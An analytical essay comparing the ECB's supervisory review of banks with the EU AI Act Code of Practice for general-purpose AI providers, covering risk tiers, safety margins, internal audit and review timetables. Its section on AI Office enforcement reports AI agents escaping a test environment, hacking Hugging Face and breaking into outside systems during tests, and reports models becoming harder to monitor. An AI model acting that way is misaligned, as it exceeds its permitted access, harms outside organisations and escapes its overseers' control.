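In 2026 the ECB imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks. trend's *EZB* (2026), an Austrian news report on the results, lists the main subjects as credit risk (33 percent of the measures), internal governance (24 percent) and operational risk (12 percent). The number of new measures fell by about half from the year before because the ECB has been concentrating on the most serious shortcomings. It had already cut the number in 2025 for the same reason. Whether this is better supervision depends on whether banks fix the smaller problems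 unprompted or learn that they can safely ignore them.

### What the 2026 guidelines change

The new guidelines apply from 1 January 2027, so the decisions that banks received in autumn 2026 predate them, although the EBA encouraged supervisors to adopt parts early. They are the third major revision since 2014 and keep the four elements and the scale from 1 to 4. The EBA (2026) says it has cut the page count by 30 percent while incorporating separate guidance on computer risks and new guidance on the EU branches of foreign banks.

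The most important change is probably to what happens after a supervisor finds a problem. The EBA draws on recent turmoil in financial markets to argue that supervisors need to act promptly and decisively as well as spot trouble early. The guidelines now contain an escalation framework, which helps supervisors choose stronger or weaker measures according to the deficiency and its root cause. Supervisors can skip steps, and no measure is automatic. Critics of slow supervision might have preferred some automatic measures, since supervisors can still hesitate to act.

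When supervisors assess a bank's governance, they now also consider whether the bank is able and willing to fix its deficiencies in good time. Two banks with the same faulty risk reports can therefore deserve different scores if one has been promising to fix its reports for five years.

ESG risks and operational resilience (the ability to keep essential services running through, say, a cyberattack) now feature throughout the assessment instead of having a separate chapter. Supervisors now give one combined score for liquidity and funding. New guidance covers credit spread risk, the danger that bonds a bank holds lose value because investors grow more nervous about the borrowers. Supervisors can review immaterial or unchanged risks more lightly, and some small, stable banks will get full assessments less often.

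The guidelines also address how a bank's capital requirement can rise without any increase in its risk. Many large banks calculate their risk weights with internal models, and recent rules set an output floor, which limits how far the result can fall below that of the standard formula. When the floor takes effect, a bank's risk-weighted assets go up although its loans are the same. Its Pillar 2 requirement is a percentage of those assets, so the capital it requires would rise too. For a bank with a requirement of 2.25 percent, an extra €5 billion of risk-weighted assets would mean about €112 million more capital. Supervisors must now check for such effects and may reset the requirement.

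### What banks were told in 2025 and 2026

The ECB (2026) published the latest results of its supervisory review on 19 November 2026 and described capital requirements for 2027 as broadly stable. Requirements and guidance for Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital come to 11.3 percent of risk-weighted assets, compared with 11.2 percent for 2026. The ECB also set binding leverage requirements for 14 banks and gave five others non-binding guidance on leverage.

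In the 2025 cycle, the ECB put total capital requirements and guidance for 2026 at 15.6 percent on average. Pillar 1 accounts for 8 percentage points of that, the Pillar 2 requirement for about 2.1 and guidance for 1.1, which leaves roughly 4.4 for buffers. The supervisor's judgement of the individual bank determines only about a fifth of the total. The rest comes from common rules and from buffers set mostly by other authorities.

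Pillar 2 requirements also vary less between banks than one might expect, given that supervisors set them for each bank individually. For the middle half of banks, the CET1 part of the 2026 requirement lies between 1.1 and 1.4 percent, the narrowest range in recent years. Large euro-area banks may have become more alike, or supervisors may find it easier to defend a figure close to those of other banks.

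The ECB introduced a new method for setting the Pillar 2 requirement in 2026, and banks' announcements give some idea of its effects. The Dutch bank ING's requirement stayed at 1.70 percent. BNP Paribas' *Notification SREP 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 0.17 percentage points to 1.90 percent, which the French bank attributes to the new method. The part that it must meet with shareholders' capital (CET1) rose by only 0.02 points, so CET1 must have made up a larger share of the old requirement.

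La Banque Postale, also French, has a requirement of 2.25 percent, according to 24matins' *Notification SREP 2026* (2026). That is the highest of the three, yet its overall CET1 requirement is the lowest, at 9.5 percent against 10.73 for BNP Paribas and 11.12 for ING. Buffers explain the difference between the two French banks. BNP Paribas must hold an extra 1.75 percent because of its importance to the financial system. A high total therefore doesn't mean the supervisor thinks badly of a bank.

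### An example: a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets

A hypothetical bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion, so each percentage point of capital is €1 billion. It lends heavily to the owners of offices and shops in two cities and has many fixed-rate mortgages. It has €17.5 billion of capital, of which €13 billion is CET1. All the figures are invented, and the calculation is simpler than the ECB's, but the result is close to the average for large euro-area banks.

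In its ICAAP, the bank estimates that its risks require €9 billion. It deducts €0.8 billion for diversification and arrives at €8.2 billion, barely more than the €8 billion it needs under Pillar 1. The board signs a statement that the bank's capital is more than adequate.

The supervisor goes through the same risks (in billions of euros):

| Risk | Pillar 1 | Bank's estimate | Supervisor's estimate | Added under Pillar 2 |
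|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Concentration in property | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Market risk | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Operational risk | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Interest rate risk | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Diversification | – | −0.8 | disregarded | – |
| **Total** | **8.0** | **8.2** | – | **2.25** |

The largest addition is for interest rates. The bank had assumed that most customers would leave their savings in place when rates rose, even if competitors paid more. The supervisor looks at what customers of similar banks did and finds this assumption optimistic. It also thinks the bank has underestimated how closely property prices in its two cities move together. It makes a small addition for the bank's old computer systems.

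The Pillar 2 requirement is therefore €2.25 billion, and the bank needs €10.25 billion before buffers. That is €2.05 billion more than its own estimate. Only €0.75 billion of the gap comes from disagreement about how large the risks are. Another €0.5 billion arises because the bank's estimate for ordinary credit risk is below the Pillar 1 figure. The supervisor accepts that estimate but doesn't let the bank use the difference to offset other risks. The remaining €0.8 billion is the diversification deduction.

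For the normative perspective, the bank modelled a recession that would reduce its CET1 ratio from 13 to 10.5 percent. In the supervisors' stress test, the ratio falls to 8.75 percent. The supervisor sets capital guidance of 1.25 percent.

The bank scores 2 for its business model, 3 for governance, 3 for risks to capital and 2 for liquidity. The supervisor sets the overall score at 3+ rather than taking the average of 2.5. It traces the optimistic assumption about savers to a model that nobody independent had checked, and it had asked for better model checks two years earlier. The decision also contains two qualitative measures. The bank must have the model validated within six months and build a single record of its property loans across all subsidiaries within a year.

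With buffers of 4 percent, the whole stack looks like this (again in billions of euros):

| Layer | Total capital | Of which CET1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar 1 | 8.00 | 4.50 |
| Pillar 2 requirement | 2.25 | 1.27 |
| Buffers | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| **Requirements and buffers** | **14.25** | **9.77** |
| Pillar 2 guidance | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **Including guidance** | **15.50** | **11.02** |

The bank has enough capital on every line, but the supervisor's decision leads it to cut its planned payment to shareholders from €2.5 billion to €1.8 billion. The full payment would have reduced its CET1 to €10.5 billion. By the bank's own estimate of its risks, with the same buffers and guidance, it would have needed only about €9.9 billion. Under the supervisor's decision, €10.5 billion would be above its requirements and buffers but about €0.5 billion below the guidance.

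## Which parts of the two self-assessments correspond?

The AI company and the bank in the two invented examples took much the same steps. Each listed its risks, worked through a bad scenario, allowed for error and decided that the result was acceptable. The table pairs the parts of a bank's ICAAP with their nearest counterparts under the Code.

| In a bank's ICAAP | Under the Code | How well they match |
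|---|---|---|
| Risk inventory | Risk identification | Well, though providers can't leave out the four specified risks |
| Risk appetite and limits | Risk tiers | Tiers work like limits, but a provider needn't state how much harm it would tolerate |
| Stress scenarios | Risk scenarios | Partly, because only the bank's scenarios have to end in an amount of money |
| Capital buffer | Safety margin | Poorly |
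| Capital adequacy statement | "Reasons for proceeding" in the Model Report | Well, though the Code doesn't require the board's signature |
| Internal validation | Outside evaluation | Partly, because they examine different things |
| Business lines, risk control and internal audit | Ownership, support and assurance | Well on paper |

### Listing risks and setting limits

Banks and providers both start with a broad list of risks and narrow it themselves. In the latest edition of its ICAAP guide, the ECB (2026) expects a bank to define its own risk categories rather than simply adopt the regulator's. The board decides which risks are material and must justify any it leaves out. A provider has less freedom at this step. A signatory can't drop loss of control from its list, however unlikely it thinks that is, whereas a bank with hardly any traded assets can explain that market risk is immaterial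 to it.

For other risks, the signatory considers features such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. This only helps with risks that someone has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores cover what companies had published by late 2025, and the Frameworks that signatories send to the AI Office may contain more.

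A bank's board also sets out its risk appetite, the types and amounts of risk the bank is willing to take. The bank turns this into limits for particular risks, subsidiaries and business areas, with a procedure for when someone reaches one. For example, it might cap its property loans at €12 billion and require a senior manager's approval for new ones once the total passes €11 billion. Risk tiers for AI models work similarly, because a company needs the safeguards for a tier when its model reaches it.

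A bank can choose its exposure because a loan officer who has reached the limit can refuse the next loan. A developer can only partly choose its exposure because it finds out what a model can do by testing it, after paying for much of the training. This is why the Code requires forecasts and tests during development, and why a company can still end up in a higher tier than it had prepared for.

Tiers also lack a stated tolerance for harm like the one behind a bank's limits. The bank can defend its €12 billion cap by showing how much it would lose if property prices fell by a third, and that its board accepts such a loss. A company that sets a cyber tier at 40 hours can explain why 40-hour tasks are dangerous, but Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated its tolerance for harm as a combination of probability and severity. Without that, an outsider can't easily tell whether 40 hours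 is strict or lax.

### Scenarios

Firms consider specific bad events in both stress scenarios and risk scenarios. A bank assumes the event has happened and calculates the effect on its capital. A provider describes how the harm could come about, then uses that description to decide what to test and to help estimate how likely the harm is. The provider's task is harder because it has to work out how the harm could happen as well as how much damage it would do.

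The ECB also expects banks to use scenarios as severe as a crisis in their most important markets, and to check at least quarterly that the scenarios are still appropriate. The Code sets no comparable standard of severity, although testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers in a scenario.

Reverse stress tests also have a counterpart in a different part of the Code, the list of conditions under which a signatory's case for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. Both exercises require the firm to look for weaknesses in a conclusion it would like to keep.

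### The written conclusion

The capital adequacy statement and the "reasons for proceeding" are probably the closest match. Each gives a conclusion and the main arguments for it, so a reviewer can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on most. The signatory must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

The bank's statement has a clearer owner because the board produces it and someone signs on the board's behalf. A Model Report needs only the approvals that the company's own procedures require. If those procedures leave approval to the chief executive, the board may not have to approve the report.

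A negative answer has a harsher consequence under the Code, however. A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable may not proceed with the model until it has fixed the problem, whereas a bank that finds its capital inadequate usually keeps operating while it raises more or reduces its risks.

### Validation and outside tests

The word "model" causes confusion because it means different things in the two assessments. A bank's risk model is a method of estimating losses, and validators check whether the method works. An AI model is the source of the risk, and outside evaluators test what it can do. Their tests provide another measurement but don't check the method behind the first one.

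An AI company needs outside checks on both what its model can do and how likely it is to cause harm. The company's testers and an outside evaluator could correctly agree that a model can do 32-hour cyber tasks, while the company badly underestimates how many criminals would use it. The Code requires outsiders to evaluate the model but doesn't require them to check the company's estimate of the probability of harm.

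The Code is stricter about independence because its evaluators must come from outside the company and not depend on it. The ECB accepts several arrangements for validation, depending on the bank's size and complexity, including separate staff within the same unit. Colleagues who share a manager may find it awkward to reject each other's work. But a signatory to the Code can sometimes skip outside evaluation if it fails to find anyone qualified, while a bank can't skip validation for that reason.

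### Who checks whom inside the company

Most listed companies, and banks in particular, divide responsibility for risk into three "lines", a model explained in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024). The first line runs the business and manages its risks. The second supports, monitors and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board and is independent of senior management.

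A bank's lending department might want to approve a large property loan, and risk control might object that the bank already has too many. Internal audit later examines whether such objections ever change a decision. The ECB expects all three of these lines of defence to review the bank's internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP). It also expects someone other than internal audit to validate the risk models, which leaves the auditors free to judge the validation as well.

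The board needs internal audit because most of its outside members work part-time and depend on executives for information. As Schuett describes it, the chief risk officer tells the board how much risk there is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and members reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information from them. Schuett warns that many details aren't public, and it is hard to know whether internal audit would have changed anything.

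Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's Code has nearly the same structure:

| Role in the Code | Who has it at an AI company | Nearest equivalent in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Business lines |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Risk control |
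| Assurance | Someone such as a head of internal audit | Internal audit |

Under the Code, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research, products or other core business that may create the risk. This is the most important thing the Code takes from banking practice, because a head of research who also judged the risks of new models would have an incentive to underestimate them.

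The arrangement in the table is optional. A signatory that adopts it can presume that it has fulfilled Measure 8.1, but the basic duty is to define responsibilities clearly and allocate them in a way that suits the company. The Code lists internal and external auditors among those who should receive responsibilities, but only "if available", and it calls for external assurance only "as appropriate". A company with no internal audit function could therefore argue that it complies, as long as someone gives the board some internal assurance.

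The AI Office could dispute such an argument, because the Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. But the company decides first what is appropriate. Banks also get some flexibility because of their size and complexity, but mostly in how they organise their internal control functions rather than whether they have them. The EBA's *Guidelines (revised) on common procedures and methodologies* (2026) include a separate section on how supervisors assess these functions.

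#### What AI companies have in place

In the public information Schuett reviewed, leading AI developers didn't seem to have internal audit functions, chief risk officers or board risk committees. Risk oversight had improved a little by late 2025. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, 90 percent for oversight by a board committee. Anthropic got 75 percent for having an executive risk officer, though it was unclear whether that officer made the decisions or challenged them. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, was the only one with a formal risk committee of managers.

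Internal audit remained the weak spot, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on it, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft did best with 50 percent because its internal auditors cover its framework, but it wasn't clear whether they examine AI risks or only check that staff follow procedure. Some companies used outside reviewers instead. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could check that a required meeting took place, for example, but not whether its decision was sensible.

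The zeros for Amazon and Meta mean that their published AI frameworks gave internal auditors no role. Both probably have internal auditors, since it would be surprising if nobody inside such large listed companies audited their accounts and controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds that developers commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certificates. It similarly finds little evidence that anyone checks company-wide governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks.

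That gap may be easier to fill than others. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance. Audits of models need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of governance rely on established methods and stay valid for longer. An experienced bank auditor who knows little about machine learning could probably find out who can stop a release, whether anyone has done so, and what happened to them afterwards.

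Internal audit has limits in any industry. Schuett notes that it slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can spot bad practices. A company could also appoint a head of internal audit mainly to satisfy the Code and then ignore the reports.

#### Resources, culture and pay

The Code requires boards to check whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team that has to wait for it may not finish testing before release. Companies must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's suggested signs include staff saying in surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and companies not retaliating against those who report risks to the authorities.

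The ECB goes further on two points. It expects a bank's board to receive ICAAP results at least quarterly, whereas Measure 8.1 sets no interval for reports to the board. It also expects banks to use risk-adjusted performance measures, for example when they set bonuses. On such a measure, a trading desk that earns €20 million at very low risk can score higher than one that earns €25 million at high risk. The Code mentions incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, but an AI company would find it hard to calculate a risk-adjusted measure for a research team because it has no agreed way to quantify the risk.

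### No common unit

In the ICAAP, banks express most of their risks in euros of capital, so they can add them together. The invented bank could add €0.6 billion for concentration in property to €0.9 billion for interest rates and compare the total with the capital it had. Some risks don't suit this measure, and banks assess the danger of running out of cash separately.

The Code accepts a word such as "moderate" as an estimate of a risk, but signatories must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. Nobody can add a "moderate" cyber risk to a "low" biological risk, so a company can only form an impression of the overall risk from the list. It may reach the same conclusion for a model with one moderate risk as for a model with four.

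Companies also define terms differently. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both companies at least quantified severity, but neither stated what probability of such harm it would accept, which is the other component of a risk estimate.

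The Code allows numerical risk estimates. Suppose a company estimates a yearly chance of 0.5 to 2 percent that its model enables a cyberattack costing €1 billion to €5 billion. The average yearly loss is then between €5 million and €100 million. This range is wide, but unlike a rating of "moderate", it shows how uncertain the company is.

Average losses can make very different risks look the same. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a €1 trillion catastrophe and a 2 percent chance of a €5 billion attack both average €100 million a year, yet few people would treat them alike. Banks avoid this problem by looking at rare losses instead of average ones. But a bank-style estimate of the loss that a firm would exceed in only one year out of a thousand would leave out the trillion-euro catastrophe, because it is too rare. Some harms in the Code, such as the manipulation of an election, also have no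 obvious price. AI companies therefore can't simply copy the banks' unit, even if they could produce the estimates.

### Nothing to check the estimates against

A bank's estimate is subject to two outside checks before any supervisor uses judgement. One is the Pillar 1 minimum, which the bank must meet even if its own figures are lower. The other is the bank's record of losses. If a bank expects 100 defaults among 10,000 similar loans and gets 200, either its estimate was flawed or the economy has changed.

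Providers have no equivalent of banks' Pillar 1 minimum, so their standards can fall together. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that allowed the company to judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. This has some logic, since holding back a model achieves less if a rival sells an equally dangerous one. But if each company relaxes its safeguards because another has, safeguards weaken across the industry without anyone having decided that this is acceptable. Banks feel the same pressure in a boom, but a competitor's recklessness doesn't lower their minimum.

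Loss data are also missing, including for the worst harms. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 percent and a critic puts it at 10 percent. A year without a disaster would have a probability of 99 percent if the company is right and 90 percent if the critic is right, so it would barely help decide between them. Ten such years in a row would have a probability of about 90 percent on the company's estimate and 35 percent on the critic's, which would favor the company, but by then the model would be long obsolete.

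Providers can test part of their reasoning, though. They can compare their capability scores with the results outsiders later got from the same model. They can also check their forecasts of when they would reach the next tier against what happened. The Code encourages such comparisons by requiring the safety margin to reflect how accurate similar assessments were in the past. A company can therefore learn fairly quickly whether it underestimates its models' capabilities, but much more slowly whether it underestimates the harm they could do.

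### A safety margin absorbs nothing

A capital buffer and a safety margin look alike because both leave room for the firm's errors. Banks even have a "management buffer", capital they choose to hold above their requirements, partly because their projections are uncertain.

Yet the better match for a safety margin is the caution in a bank's estimates. The ECB expects a bank that is unsure of its methods to use more conservative figures. The AI company in the earlier example did this when it raised its model's score from 32 hours to 41.6, assuming the model was more dangerous than the tests had shown. The higher score made the company less likely to release the model with weak safeguards, but the company didn't set anything aside in case the safeguards failed.

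Capital still works when the bank's estimate is wrong, because shareholders bear the unexpected loss. It also covers risks the bank never considered, since capital held against property loans can absorb losses from fraud. A safety margin on a cyber tier, by contrast, offers no protection if the AI company has misjudged biological risk.

If criminals use the model to lock hospital records, a 30 percent margin doesn't restore the files. The company may prevent further attacks by blocking the users, repairing the filter or withdrawing the model. Article 55 doesn't require it to hold money for the victims, and even if it did, that money could cover a hospital's costs but not reverse a patient's death.

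Bank supervisors can tolerate considerable error in a bank's internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP), because a bank with enough capital can survive a bad estimate. Providers of general-purpose AI models have to get more right in advance, with less data. This difference is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base AI regulation on bank supervision, and better documentation won't solve it.

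### A whole firm or one model

An ICAAP covers the whole bank and its subsidiaries, including risks that build up across them. A Model Report normally covers one model. A signatory may write a single report for several models if readers couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others, but the Code doesn't require a report on all of them together. The Framework covers the company, but it mainly describes methods and criteria rather than the total risk of everything the company sells.

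A company might sell a cheap, fast model and an expensive, more capable one. A criminal group could use the cheap model to search thousands of networks for weaknesses and the expensive one to break into the few that look promising. Each model's Model Report might reasonably find the risk acceptable, because neither model alone could do the whole job at a price the group could afford. By contrast, a bank that divided its property loans between two subsidiaries would have to add them up when assessing its risk.

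However, adding up the risks of a company's individual AI models would often be wrong. Two loans can both default, but a weak model adds little danger if everyone who might misuse it can already use a stronger one. A company-wide assessment would have to cover how models work in combination, as well as models the company uses only internally. The Code gives companies some reason to do this, since they must consider how others will build a model into larger systems, but it leaves information about the company's overall risk spread over several documents.

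### Banks use judgement too

A defender of the Code could reply that this comparison makes the banks' assessments look more rigorous than they are. Some of their risks are also hard to measure, such as reputational damage or an unprecedented lawsuit. The ECB doesn't let banks omit these risks for lack of data. It expects a "sufficiently conservative" figure, which may rest on expert judgement. A bank that puts its reputational risk at €200 million may be guessing just as much as a provider that calls its cyber risk moderate.

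Banks' self-assessments have also varied. In an older FAQ, the ECB described them as "very heterogeneous" and saw considerable progress at only some of the large banks. In some countries, people used "ICAAP" to mean little more than writing a report for the supervisor. Banks didn't all take the exercise equally seriously, even with a common unit and a legal duty, so it would be unfair to expect uniform Model Reports from AI companies within a few years.

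The reply is right about the hardest risks, but these are usually a small part of a bank's total. In the invented ICAAP, ordinary credit risk made up €6.5 billion of the €9 billion before diversification, and banks have long records of which borrowers repay. A provider, by contrast, has to rely on judgement for almost every important estimate of harm.

A figure is useful even when it is partly a guess. A supervisor who thinks €200 million is too low can compare it with similar banks and argue for €300 million, but can do little to dispute "moderate" except propose another word. However, a figure can look more reliable than it is. Banks must hold more capital when uncertainty makes their figure more cautious, which gives them a reason to collect better data. A safety margin could have the same effect on AI companies if greater uncertainty meant a larger margin and, in turn, stronger safeguards.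 The Code allows for this but lets the company set the size of the margin, subject to the AI Office's assessment of its reasons.

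## How does each authority review what it receives, and how often?

A signatory that chooses a thin safety margin has to give the AI Office its reasons, but the AI Office doesn't have to reply. Bank supervisors must review every bank and respond to what it sends them. Each large euro-area bank gets a written decision once a year.

### The duty to review

Article 97 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires supervisors to review how each bank manages its risks and determine whether its capital and liquidity are sufficient. They can adjust the frequency and depth of the review to the bank's size and importance, but they must update it at least annually for banks in their examination programme. The score from 1 to 4 comes from the EBA's guidelines, not the Directive. According to *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience*, the ECB's report on its reforms, the ECB's binding decisions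 must set out the facts, legal reasons and supervisory considerations behind them. A bank that disagrees can therefore contest specific points.

The AI Act contains no comparable duty. Under *Article 89* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office "may take the necessary actions to monitor" whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories keep to the Code. Articles 90 to 93, which cover alerts from the scientific panel and the Commission's formal powers, also allow action without requiring it. None of these five articles requires the Office to approve, score or answer a Framework or a Model Report. The Code adds no such duty, because only signatories make commitments in it. The closest duty is in Article 52, which requires the Commission to reject a provider's claim that its model poses no systemic risk if the provider can't substantiate it.

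A provider is guaranteed a formal decision only if the European Commission chooses to open proceedings that could end in a fine. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), if the Commission then finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a decision. It can still reopen the case if, for example, the provider's information was misleading or the model's risks change significantly.

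An authority that must answer every report can end up spending as much effort on trivial ones as on alarming ones, a problem the ECB has been trying to fix since 2023. Leaving the AI Office free not to answer may avoid this, but then a company that has heard nothing for six months doesn't know whether the Office accepted its reasoning or never opened the file, and the public knows even less. By contrast, if a bank fails soon after a favourable decision, investigators can see what the supervisors had concluded and why.

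Neither authority normally has to approve a self-assessment before the firm acts on it. A bank keeps lending while the supervisor reads its ICAAP, and a signatory may release a model on the day it files the Model Report. But EU law requires supervisors to approve a bank's first use of an internal model for its Pillar 1 requirement, and any material change to that model. The ECB describes this process as lengthy and says that banks have had to maintain several versions of a model in parallel while they wait. Requiring the AI Office to approve models before release would probably cause similar delays, at least at first.

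### How the ECB is changing its review

A joint supervisory team, the standing group of ECB and national staff assigned to one large bank, used to assess all of the bank's risks every year. Now it does a core assessment every year and examines other subjects, which the ECB calls modules, over several years. The team chooses modules according to the bank's risk profile, recent changes and the ECB's priorities. For example, if a bank has few traded assets but many property loans, the team might examine its market risk closely only every third year and its property loans every year.

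Since July 2025, the ECB has also had banks certify for themselves that they have fixed minor shortcomings. Banks keep the evidence for five years, and supervisors check samples from time to time. Supervisors still examine the evidence themselves for serious shortcomings. The change brings the ECB a little closer, on minor matters, to the AI Office, which relies on the firm's word.

Supervisors now try to order a remedy as soon as they find a problem instead of waiting for the annual decision. This partly explains why the number of new qualitative measures in those decisions fell from about 700 in 2021 to under 400 in 2025. The ECB's demands on banks have therefore fallen less than that number has.

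The same reform changed the method for setting the Pillar 2 requirement. Previously, a team chose the total from a range based on the weighted average of the bank's scores, then divided it among the risks, using the bank's ICAAP figures to help. Since the 2026 cycle, the team has set a separate amount for each risk. An average is now less likely to hide an unusually severe risk, and the bank can see more easily what would lower its requirement.

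When supervisors review less each year, problems may arise in a module they have neglected. To address this, the ECB lets teams change their plans when circumstances change, but this works only if someone notices the change in time.

### Technical compliance dialogues

The AI Office's counterpart to this regular contact is the technical compliance dialogue. The European Commission says the Office uses these talks to assess compliance and to answer providers' questions, and that it expected to intensify them after August 2026. A dialogue can be quick and candid because engineers can explain a test result without drafting a legal submission.

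In the ECB's supervisory dialogue, a team discusses its draft findings with the bank's management. This happens at a fixed point in the calendar and leads to a decision. The AI Office also holds dialogues with companies, but they have no publicly known timetable and the Commission doesn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the Office has ever persuaded a company to change a risk tier or delay a release.

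Dialogue also affects who has to answer formal information requests. More than 30 companies across the United States, Europe and Asia received the first requests in August, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said some providers received none because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them. Skipping the formal request saves effort on both sides, but it may leave a weaker record of what the cooperative companies told the Office.

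### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Two incidents from the summer have dominated the Office's first months of enforcement. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. This sequence follows the Commission's promise to use dialogue before formal powers. The Euronews report, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), describes the Commission as investigating both companies.

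Virkkunen said in October that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting to discuss models that escape human control, whether humans can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself. In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

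The Office evidently reads what it receives and asks for more. But its publicly known questions are mainly about incidents and security, and no verdict on any company's Framework or Model Report has become public. A company could answer every question about Hugging Face well and still have chosen its biological risk tiers badly.

Uuk also reports on an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office does have some sources besides the companies' management. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes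 a secure channel for people who work with providers to report violations, and another for businesses that build products on a provider's model. An employee could use the first to tell the Office that a Model Report left out a worrying test.

### The two calendars

Suppose a company determines on Monday 4 January 2027 that a model in training will pass the compute threshold. The model is the company's first systemic-risk model and is due for release on Tuesday 1 June. The table shows the company's deadlines under the Act and the European Commission's Code alongside a large bank's year. The bank's dates from June to October follow the ECB's new timetable, and the others are typical or invented.

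| 2027 | AI company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| January | Notifies the Commission by the 18th | Works on its ICAAP, using figures for the end of 2026 |
| February | Confirms its Framework by the 15th and sends it by the 22nd | Reports its year-end capital figures |
| March | Starts using the model in-house | Submits its ICAAP |
| April and May | Completes the full risk assessment | Receives inspectors, who examine its property loans |
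| June | Releases the model on the 1st and sends the Model Report that day, or by the 22nd at the latest | Discusses the draft findings with its supervisors, between mid-June and mid-July |
| July | No fixed deadline | Receives the draft decision by the end of the month and has four weeks to comment |
| October | No fixed deadline | Receives the final decision by the end of the month |
| December | Sends an updated Model Report by the 1st | Learns which reviews and inspections to expect in 2028 |
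| June 2028 | Assesses its Framework by the 1st | Discusses the next draft findings |

The bank also reports its capital every quarter and its liquidity every month. In 2027 it may have to take part in the EU-wide stress test. The AI company has no regular reporting of this kind. Between June and December, it has to report to the AI Office only if something happens.

A signatory may send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give the signatory's reasons for accepting the risks and anything that materially changes the wider picture of risk, but it need not include the full test results. The AI Office may therefore lack the evidence for the signatory's conclusion for up to three weeks after the model reaches customers.

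The December update is due only if the model is still among the company's most capable. The company can skip it if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. But some events, such as a serious incident, require an earlier update. If the company materially changes the model, for instance by giving it new tools, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed version.

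In the 12-month assessment, the company checks whether its Framework suits the models it expects to have over the following year and whether it has followed the Framework. It must list any lapses and the reasons for them. That list would be among the most useful parts of the process to a supervisor, but the Code only requires signatories to send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, so the Office would probably have to ask for the assessment.

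### Is either pace fast enough?

The bank's timetable is slow. The decision it receives in October 2027 sets its capital requirement for 2028, so in December 2028 it will hold capital based on an ICAAP that describes its position two years earlier. This delay is tolerable for most loans, because a bank can't replace its whole loan book in a few months, but the timetable is too slow for a bank run, which can be over in days. Monthly liquidity figures and the ECB's freedom to act between decisions matter more in a run, and the ECB's reform puts more weight on early action for this reason.

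AI companies have much shorter deadlines, but the AI Office has no deadline for reading what they send. In 2024 the ECB took an average of 97 days to assess whether a proposed director or manager was suitable, down from 109 the year before. If the AI Office took 97 days to review the Model Report in the example, it would finish on 6 September, more than halfway to the next update. Its first real case has already taken longer. Four months after the hack of Hugging Face, the Commission was still asking OpenAI what it had changed.

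A thorough review may often concern a model that the company has already replaced. The review is still useful if it finds a fault in the company's methods, since the next model will go through the same process. This suggests that the AI Office should review the Frameworks slowly and carefully, and read Model Reports quickly for signs of serious danger. The ECB divides its work in a roughly similar way between its core assessment and its modules, though it has to complete the core assessment every year.

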